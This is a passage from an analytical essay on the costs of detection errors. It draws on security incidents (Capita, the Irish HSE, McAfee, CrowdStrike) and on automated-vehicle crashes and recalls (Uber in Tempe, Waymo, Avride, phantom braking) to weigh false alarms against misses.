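In the four-outcome table, this was a hit for the detector but a miss for the organisation as a whole. The ICO found that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attack to a single device. Capita objected that its software had stopped the script immediately. The ICO replied that the script had still run long enough to download both tools, and that isolating the device needed a person. The ICO also thought the software should have raised the alert to the highest priority once it identified those tools, so the software had also misclassified the severity of the threat.

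Capita's *Chief Financial Officer's review* (2024) reports a charge of £25.3m for the 2023 incident, before any insurance payment. The ICO later fined the company £14m, after first proposing £45m. The total of £39.3m is only a rough measure of the cost to Capita, because the charge includes spending on better security, which has value beyond repairing the damage, but no provision for legal claims. By April 2024 Capita faced one such claim on behalf of 3,973 people. The fine transfers money from Capita to the state. Capita should therefore count it when choosing how to respond to alerts, but a regulator adding up the harm to society should instead count the harm to the people whose data the attacker stole.

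### The Irish health service: antivirus in monitor mode

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, had eight weeks to catch the attackers who disabled its systems in May 2021. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE, the attack began on 18 March when a staff member opened a malicious Excel file. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* reports that on 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools popular with ransomware groups, on the same workstation. The law firm BLG (2022) notes that the software did not block the malicious commands because it was in monitor mode.

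Monitor mode keeps false alarms from interrupting anyone's work, but it also lets real attacks continue unless somebody acts on the detection. PwC lists several later warnings that nobody at the HSE investigated. One hospital found malicious activity on a central server on 10 May, another alerted the HSE on 12 May, and on 13 May the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The attackers ran the Conti ransomware at 01:00 the next morning, and by 02:50 hospitals were reporting encrypted systems.

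The HSE then shut down its entire network, including systems the ransomware had not touched, to contain the damage. In effect, it had to treat every machine as infected because it had not found the infected ones in time. Radiotherapy stopped for days at five centres, and staff across the country went back to paper records. The HSE needed 130 days to decrypt all its servers, even though the attackers released a decryption key within a week.

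Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), reported that the attack on the HSE cost €37m in running expenses and €14m in capital spending in 2021. These figures exclude staff time, the costs of hospitals that the HSE funds but does not own, and any cost of delayed treatment. The auditor stated that nobody had quantified the full cost.

The same attackers gained access to Ireland's Department of Health on 11 May, but did much less damage there. On 13 May the department's monitoring company reported two pieces of malware, and the department called in outside help and installed a security tool the same day. When the attackers tried to run Conti on 14 May, the tool prevented widespread encryption. The department still shut down email and other services, and took a month to restore one of its connections to shared government systems. The comparison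 supports responding quickly, but speed may not explain the whole difference, because the HSE had over 70,000 devices to protect and the attackers had been in its network for far longer.

### A false alarm on every machine at once

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its corporate customers an update that caused its software to flag svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows, as a virus. Many legitimate programs run through this file, but malware often injects itself into the same process (Krebs on Security, 2010), so it makes sense for a detector to inspect it. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and affected computers restarted repeatedly, according to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010). The error came from a virus definition, a pattern for recognising known malware, but a learned classifier that flagged the same file could do the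 same damage.

Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that the software companies used to distribute McAfee's updates had apparently spread the bad update faster and could not undo it, because the affected machines had lost their network connections. A technician had to repair each machine by hand. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* describes a multinational with 50,000 PCs caught in the restart loop. If each repair took half an hour, that company needed 25,000 hours of work, or about twelve years for one full-time technician.

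AP's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk, reboots PCs* (2010) reported that Rhode Island Hospital sent non-trauma emergency patients to other hospitals and postponed some elective surgery. Some of the harm was therefore the same kind as in Ireland, though McAfee posted a corrected update the same day and no records were stolen. The total number of computers affected is uncertain, but Svensson's *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs* put it at thousands at least and possibly hundreds of thousands. McAfee estimated that the update had affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. That small percentage averages over customers who lost nothing and customers who lost most of their computers.

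The larger outage of 19 July 2024 began when CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, distributed a faulty configuration file that made its software crash Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under 80 minutes, but many customers still had to repair machines by hand. The software had not mistaken a clean file for malware, so the outage is no evidence about its false positive rate. But it shows how widely an error can spread when security software has deep access to the operating system and takes updates from one supplier. A false alarm on an essential Windows file could spread in the same way.

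Vendors can limit this kind of damage by sending each update to a small group of machines first and watching for problems. Everyone else then waits longer for protection against new malware, so a slower rollout prevents some mass false alarms but causes some additional misses.

### Alerts that nobody answers

Most false alarms don't disable anything, but they still take up attention and reduce trust in later alerts. The antivirus company ESET warns that administrators who face hundreds of false alarms may loosen their settings, and that an attacker could deliberately provoke them into doing so.

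The documented problem at Capita was a shortage of analysts, which could explain its slow responses even if the analysts trusted the alerts. The company had one analyst per shift, and from November 2022 to March 2023 it met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts. Capita blamed an unusually large number of alerts, but the regulator, the ICO, pointed out that its performance had been worse in December and January, when there were fewer. The ICO cited studies suggesting that a centre with about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts per shift. At that volume, one analyst on duty at all times would have about seven minutes per alert.

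In March 2023, Capita answered about 25% of high-priority alerts on time. At that rate, an organisation whose detector flags 99% of intrusions would respond in time to about 25% of them. A perfect detector would raise that share by a quarter of a percentage point. If most alerts are false, halving the false ones could nearly double it, because the same analysts would have far fewer alerts to answer. Reducing false alarms can therefore stop more intrusions than raising the detection rate.

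### Why vendors keep false alarms rare

The argument for accepting more false alarms is that the harm they do is usually limited. Bold and colleagues contrast the predictable cost of filtering them with the unpredictable and typically large cost of a ransomware infection. Their random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, missed none of the ransomware in their test and had a precision of 92.73%. Because their data contained almost equal numbers of ransomware and clean programs, this precision implies that the model flagged roughly 8% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would block about one in thirteen new programs on an ordinary office computer.

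Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms, because antivirus software checks so many clean files. Suppose a vendor's software protects 10 million computers and checks 1,000 new clean files on each one every year. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, each computer would have one false alarm a year on average, which an individual user might tolerate. A company with 50,000 computers would have about 137 a day. Even a rate of one in a million would cause 10,000 false alarms a year across all the vendor's customers.

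These errors also tend to happen at the same time, because many customers run the same detector on the same files. If one in 1,000 of a company's 50,000 computers fails each day, its help desk has 50 to repair. If all 50,000 fail on one day in every thousand, the average is the same, but the company stops working that day. The harm grows faster than the number of failed machines, so adding up the harm from each false alarm separately underestimates the total.

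Misses can be correlated too, since every customer's detector has the same blind spots. When a false alarm comes from a bad update, the vendor delivers the error to every customer within hours, but an attacker usually has to get malware to each victim, which gives the vendor time to react. Microsoft began blocking Bad Rabbit after nine customers had run it. The main exception is malware that spreads by itself. PwC observed that the damage in Ireland could have been far worse if Conti had been able to spread by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

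Vendors also have a commercial reason to limit false alarms. Customers can blame the attacker for a missed intrusion, but a mass false alarm is plainly the vendor's fault. ESET argues that some false alarms can do more damage than an infection, and gives the example of a car factory that halts because antivirus software has deleted part of the production line's software. The example is hypothetical, and ESET was criticising competitors' products as too aggressive, but McAfee's update shows that the danger is real. A vendor can therefore be right to cap false alarms strictly even if a typical miss does far more harm than a typical false alarm. Its settings apply to millions of machines, many of which have other defences against the malware its product misses.

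### Where aggressive blocking fits

The case for a low blocking threshold is much stronger on a machine that rarely runs anything new. If a server has a fixed set of 50 programs, a detector that wrongly flags 8% of them will raise about four false alarms. An administrator can approve those four programs before turning blocking on, and few more false alarms will occur until the software changes. Monitor mode is useful for finding them, as long as somebody reads the results and then switches to blocking.

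Allowlisting blocks every program that is not on an approved list. ESET recommends it for restricted environments such as bank terminals, where identical machines run only a few applications. The list needs maintenance because blocking automatic updates can leave a machine running a vulnerable version of a program. Exceptions for updates solve that problem but give attackers another way in. A factory may also run a fixed set of programs, but one wrong block could stop production, so the factory needs more careful testing and someone available to reverse a mistake at once.

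Aggressive settings also make sense for accounts and machines that could let an attacker take over the rest of the network, provided that the automatic response is cheap to undo, such as isolating an employee's laptop. If each wrongful isolation costs £200 in lost work, Capita's £39.3m would pay for about 196,500 of them, or 100 a day for more than five years. This comparison overstates the case for other companies, because Capita's incident was one of the worst on record in Britain and most ignored alerts don't end that way. It also doesn't apply to a server that a thousand people depend on, where one wrongful isolation could cost far more than £200 and an attacker might trigger it on purpose.

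## How a perception error becomes a crash

When a malware scanner misses a file, other defences may still have hours or days to stop the attack. In a self-driving car, a perception error passes through several more stages of software within seconds, and the harm depends on how those stages respond. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software classified her several ways, but never as a pedestrian, and never braked hard.

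The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and gave more technical detail in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The two reports trace the error from the first radar return to the brakes.

### From a detection to the brakes

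Uber's car detected objects around it with lidar, radar and cameras. The software then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It linked successive sightings of the object to calculate its speed and heading. To predict the object's path, it combined this tracking history with a *goal*, the typical behaviour of that class of object in that place. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along the lane. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or steering. In an emergency it could brake hard, within limits Uber had set.

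A wrong label therefore does harm mainly through the later stages. It can cause the car to predict the wrong path for an object or to respond wrongly, such as by driving around an object it should wait for. The error may not matter if it changes neither the prediction nor the response.

A missed object has no track and no predicted path, so later stages can't correct the error unless a sensor detects the object in time.

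It is hard to write a cost matrix for a perception system because the same error can cause different amounts of harm. An engineer could assign one cost to labelling a pedestrian as a bicycle and another to labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle, but the harm of either mistake depends on where the person is walking and what path the software predicts. Similarly, missing an object for a tenth of a second at 100 metres is far less dangerous than missing it until contact.

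The two errors often look the same from outside the car. The NTSB investigated crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles, and found no record that either the driver or the car's systems braked or steered beforehand. This could happen if the software never detected the vehicles, or if it detected them but dismissed them as harmless. The Tempe car's logs show which error occurred in that crash.

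### How the labels changed in Tempe

The crash happened at 9:58 pm on a dry road with street lighting. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. Radar first detected her when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

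The table gives the labels and predicted paths in the car's log, as the NTSB published them.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and left lane, alternating |
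| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on its path |

Whenever an object's label changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's tracking history. Without earlier positions, it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If a label lasted long enough, the software built up a new history and predicted movement again. This took about 0.3 seconds for one of the "vehicle" labels and 0.1 seconds for a "bicycle" label. But the software then also applied the goal for that class, and predicted that the woman would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, when she was walking across the lane.

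When the label changed, the system lost the evidence that she was crossing, and the labels led it to predict her path wrongly. A wrong label that stayed the same might have done less harm, because her successive positions would have shown sideways movement. Even then, the goal assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle could have shifted the predicted path back towards the lane.

At 1.5 seconds the software classified the woman as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane, and it planned to steer around her on the right. That would have been reasonable for a box in the road, but she was walking towards the right. After another 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked. The software changed the label back to "bicycle", this time with a predicted path in the car's own lane, and finally registered an emergency. It detected the danger because the predicted path was right, even though the label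 was still wrong.

A correct label alone would not have been enough. Uber's software had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it assigned no goal to a pedestrian in the middle of a block. It could still predict from her observed speed that she would cross, but only if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, because it lost her tracking history whenever the label changed.

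This gap involved a foreseeable situation. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and their training covered such crossings. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly about 88 metres away, or 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version also contained other changes. The replay is therefore stronger evidence for the NTSB's account of what went wrong than for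 any claim about how the new software would handle other pedestrians.

### The second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake immediately. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called *action suppression*, that applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

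Once the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. In Tempe it was too late to prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It is unclear whether the slowdown had begun when the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Most of its earlier loss of speed was for a right turn the software had planned at the next junction.

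A simplified calculation shows how much a second can matter. At 40 mph a car covers 17.9 metres per second. If it brakes at 0.7 g, or about 6.9 m/s², it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{17.9^2}{2\times 6.9}\approx 23\text{ m}$$

to stop. Suppose the car starts braking at the point where it would otherwise hit a pedestrian 1.2 seconds later. It has 21.5 metres left, which is slightly too little, and it hits her at about 11 mph. If it starts 0.2 seconds before contact, it has only 3.6 metres left and hits her at about 37 mph. The car has 8% of its original kinetic energy at the lower impact speed and 85% at the higher one.

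These figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second before the crash and 20 after it. The next table repeats the calculation with each limit.

| Braking starts | Full force at once | Builds up at the later limit | Builds up at the limit in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds before contact | 11 mph | 18 mph | 31 mph |
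| 0.2 seconds before contact | 37 mph | 39 mph | 40 mph |

With the limit in force in 2018, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum permitted force. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped less than the simple calculation suggests, and much less than an earlier correct prediction. From 44.6 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. It was still about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the software predicted a bicycle moving along the left lane. One second later, the car was about 28 metres away and could no longer stop within those limits.

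The car could also brake harder than the limits allowed. Tempe police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 mph could stop in about 18 metres if its brakes took effect immediately.

Uber's worry about false alarms was legitimate, because braking hard for nothing can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system that was likely to make such errors. It objected more strongly to the rule against hard braking when a crash had become unavoidable. The expected-cost rule supports that objection, because refusing to brake before an unavoidable collision makes sense only if the collision does the same harm at any speed. Uber's rule also prevented hard braking when a false alarm had become less likely, since the software had already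 spent a second checking the hazard and the obstacle was still in the car's path.

By December 2018 Uber had removed both the delay and the rule against braking when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and a car braking at 0.7 g can stop from that speed in about 9 metres. A car at 45 mph has to react to objects that are further away and harder to identify, so the result may not hold at that speed.

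### The operator and the missing backup

Uber's design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was supposed to watch the road and keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, so she was looking away for almost the whole time the software was mislabelling the pedestrian. The car gave her no alert when the one-second delay began. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

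The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also listed three failures at Uber as contributing causes. The company's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate, its oversight of operators was ineffective, and it had no adequate way of dealing with *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing causes were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

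Everyone involved knew that the software was experimental and would make mistakes, so Uber put an operator in the car to catch them. This explains the emphasis on her despite the software's many faults. But how well she paid attention also depended partly on the design. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and people are bad at watching a car that nearly always drives correctly. The human backup was therefore weakest in the situation Uber needed it for, a rare error after a long run of uneventful driving.

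The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked when a person was driving, could have been another backup, but they switched off when Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo feared that their radars would interfere with each other because they used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them. The car didn't need to stop in those cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph.

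Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support when it recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary XC90 of the same model year either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Uber had replaced a simple system that could brake for pedestrians with a more sophisticated one that was worse at doing so in this emergency. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

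### Waymo and stopped school buses

There is less public information about more recent cases. Much of it consists of filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and the companies themselves supply the descriptions of software faults.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, several Waymo robotaxis passed buses that were signaling this way, some after first stopping. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in October. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the car in the Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation drove around the bus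 close to where students were getting off.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have features that keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses, and these features had not caused the problem before the release. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

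In this account, the car had detected the bus and begun to yield, but a mistaken prediction triggered a planning rule that was sensible in other situations. Waymo changed the rule so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The case shows why testing one stage alone is risky. A new prediction method could forecast most vehicles more accurately than the old one and still make the car less safe if its remaining errors triggered a dangerous response.

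Waymo reported no collisions from this fault but linked it to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It said that it had updated every affected car by 17 November. But the Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December. At least eight of those 20 were not among the 12 that Waymo linked to the fault, which suggests that some had another cause.

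On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past while students were boarding.

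A human reviewer made this classification error after the car deferred an uncertain case. The car had already stopped, so waiting longer would have done little harm. A safer rule might have required stronger evidence for driving on than for staying put, for example by asking a second reviewer. Drivers also make this mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. That does not make the error less dangerous for the children, but it matters for judging whether the robotaxi was worse than the drivers around it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

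In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

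The timing of the incidents casts doubt on the fix but doesn't prove that it failed. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025 and finished replacing it two months later, and almost a year has passed since then. More incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if the rate fell. Waymo's evidence has a similar weakness, because the months without citations include the summer holidays. The fix could also have corrected the prediction fault but left other causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants. For most of the incidents after the recall, it is unknown where the fault lay.

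The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of how much harm this error could do. In one of 19 violations the Austin district had documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo's May 2026 recall concerns a planning fault. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as a tendency to slow down but not stop for a lane that might be impassable on faster roads.

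The perception system had given the planner the warning it needed, although the word "potentially" in Waymo's description suggests that the car could not tell how deep the water was. Slowing is often a good response to uncertainty, but it works less well for a flood because a car may lose control in deep water even at low speed. Slowing helps only if the car can judge the depth before it reaches the water, or comes to a stop if it can't.

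Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, which may be why the software treated these roads differently, though Waymo's filing does not give a reason. As an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely, but this proved insufficient. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in Dallas and five other cities in May, after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta. The videos do not establish whether the cars failed to detect the water or detected it and drove in anyway.

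A separate 2026 recall seems to involve perception more directly. NHTSA says the software on some Waymo cars could let them enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo planned an update to help the cars avoid entering these zones and detect when they were in one. This suggests that the cars did not reliably recognise the zones, though a description of the fault would be stronger evidence.

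### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. The cause of the crash is still unknown.

A parked SUV can hide a child from every sensor on a car. Until the child appears, the perception system has nothing to classify, so failing to detect her is not an error in the ordinary sense. The planner can still allow for a hidden child, because children are more likely to run into the road near a school in the morning. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

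A car braking at 0.7 g stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph but in about 3.3 metres from 15 mph, not counting the distance it travels while detecting a child and applying the brakes. If a child appeared 6 metres ahead, the slower car could stop in time and the faster one could not, even with identical perception. These speeds are illustrative, since NHTSA's opening document does not give the speed of the Waymo car. The investigation may find that the fault lay in planning, that the car detected the child or braked too late after the child became visible, or that the software was not at fault.

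### Avride's 16 crashes

Avride's robotaxis, which carry Uber passengers in Dallas, had a wider range of problems. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, which caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked their lane. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) describes a car that hit the door of a parked truck and another that merged into a van while avoiding a truck. In some crashes another driver had turned into the robotaxi, so the software may not have caused them all.

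Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August after its own review. The company found that its software could veer or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle alongside. It traced this to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that the software could carry out "with high confidence", and corrected the fault by restricting sideways manoeuvres and blocking lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. The remedy, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), suggests that planning was the main fault in these cases. Prediction errors may have contributed, because a planner can assign high confidence to a lane change if the software predicts that the neighbouring car will move out of the way.

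The recall doesn't explain the other kinds of crash, and their cause remains unknown. A car that hits a dumpster may have failed to detect it, misjudged how far it stuck out into the lane, or detected it correctly and planned too narrow a gap. The number of incidents is also uncertain. According to Avride's filing, NHTSA's investigation cited 21, but NHTSA's own document lists 16.

An operator was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes, but Jones reports that only one crash report mentioned an attempt to intervene. The operators may have been distracted, as in Tempe, but Avride says the sideways manoeuvres could begin with so little warning that an operator had no time to prevent a collision, even when the car was using its indicator. In July 2026 the company released an update that warns the operator of a possible collision during such a manoeuvre, and by 8 August it had installed it on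 60% of its fleet.

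## What false alarms cost on the road

Uber programmed its test car to wait one second before emergency braking because the company was concerned about false alarms. When a car brakes suddenly, the driver behind may not stop in time, and if the car stays stopped, it can block an ambulance. Drivers who are tired of false alarms may also switch the system off, so it can no longer prevent crashes.

Whether a following car can stop in time depends mainly on how far behind it is. If both cars brake equally hard, they avoid a collision as long as the gap between them, measured in seconds, is longer than the second driver's reaction time. If a car brakes at 0.7 g from 45 mph and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car will hit the first at a closing speed of about 23 mph. With a two-second gap, it would stop in time.

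A false activation can make a heavy truck lose control even when no vehicle is behind it. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes one on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median.

### Investigations of unexpected braking

Drivers call unneeded braking "phantom braking". NHTSA has opened several investigations into it, with very different results.

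| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Alleged crashes | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis opened April 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened January 2025, still pending that December |

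The Tesla investigation began in February 2022 with 354 complaints about 416,000 cars. It concerned adaptive cruise control and the driver-assistance features built on it, not emergency braking. According to NHTSA's closing notice (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speeds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. Even a loss of 20 mph spread evenly over three seconds shortens the gap to a car behind by only about 13 metres, and a two-second gap at 70 mph is 63 metres. This helps explain why there were so many reports but no crashes.

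Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, so that number is a poor measure of how often cars braked for nothing. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not mean the cars had no defect.

The Honda investigations concern automatic emergency braking (AEB), which can brake much harder. The CR-V and Accord investigation began in February 2022 with 278 complaints and six crashes. By the time NHTSA upgraded the investigation in April 2024, it had linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to the alleged defect. About half of the injury incidents must have happened without a reported crash, which suggests that hard braking can hurt people by itself. Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord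 Phantom Braking* gives the vehicle and report totals and notes that NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall.

In the Insight and Passport case, Honda told NHTSA (2025) that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists the investigation as pending, with no recall.

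In 2026, a jury found for Honda in a class action over automatic emergency braking (AEB) in some CR-V and Accord models. According to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, the company argued that an imperfect system can still prevent rear-end collisions. Some owners had stopped driving their cars, although they could turn the system off with a button. These complaints don't show how many drivers switch AEB off, but even a small share could matter. If a more sensitive version prevents 55% of a given type of crash instead of 50%, that gain is lost once about 9% of drivers switch it off in response.

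NHTSA has also been investigating Freightliner trucks since May 2023. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article about the braking rules, reports 18 complaints of false activation. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane.

### How designers suppress false alarms

One common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until a hazard appears in several successive sensor frames. Suppose each frame has a 1% chance of showing an obstacle that isn't there. If these errors were independent, requiring three frames in a row would reduce the chance to one in a million. The improvement is much smaller in practice because real errors tend to occur in consecutive frames.

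The delay matters most when the car has little room to stop. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres in that time. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of an obstacle would instead hit it at about 17 mph. A real obstacle may also be missing from one of the frames, which could restart the count.

A car can safely wait to confirm that an obstacle is real while it can still stop comfortably. Suppose a car that can brake at 0.7 g detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead. At 25 mph, it has about 3.7 seconds before it must brake, and at 45 mph it has one second. At 70 mph it needs 71 metres to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision.

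Another method requires two sensors to agree, so that a shadow in a camera image doesn't trigger braking unless radar also detects something. But the system then misses any hazard that either sensor misses. If a camera and a radar each detect 95% of hazards and their errors are independent, the system detects only about 90%. NHTSA found that the timing of some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the company's move from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Radar may have suppressed some false alarms, but the timing alone does not establish the cause.

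Radar also produces false alarms. It measures approach speed well, but many automotive radars judge height poorly, so an overhead sign can look like a stopped car. Designers can reduce these errors by ignoring radar returns from stationary objects, but this also discards returns from real stopped cars. To detect a stopped car, the system must then rely on its cameras or on having tracked it while it was still moving.

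A designer can also delay the braking, as Uber did, but at 45 mph a car travels 20 metres in one second. If the car instead brakes gently, at 0.2 g, while the system checks the hazard, it loses about 4 mph in that second and shortens any emergency stop that follows by about 5 metres. The brake lights also warn the driver behind, and gentle braking does little harm if the obstacle turns out to be a shadow.

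### Why one braking threshold is wrong

The expected-cost rule gives a different braking threshold for each situation. Let $p$ be the probability that an obstacle is real, $H$ the harm of hitting it, and $B$ the harm that hard braking does whether or not the obstacle is real. If braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake when $pH > B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{H}.$$

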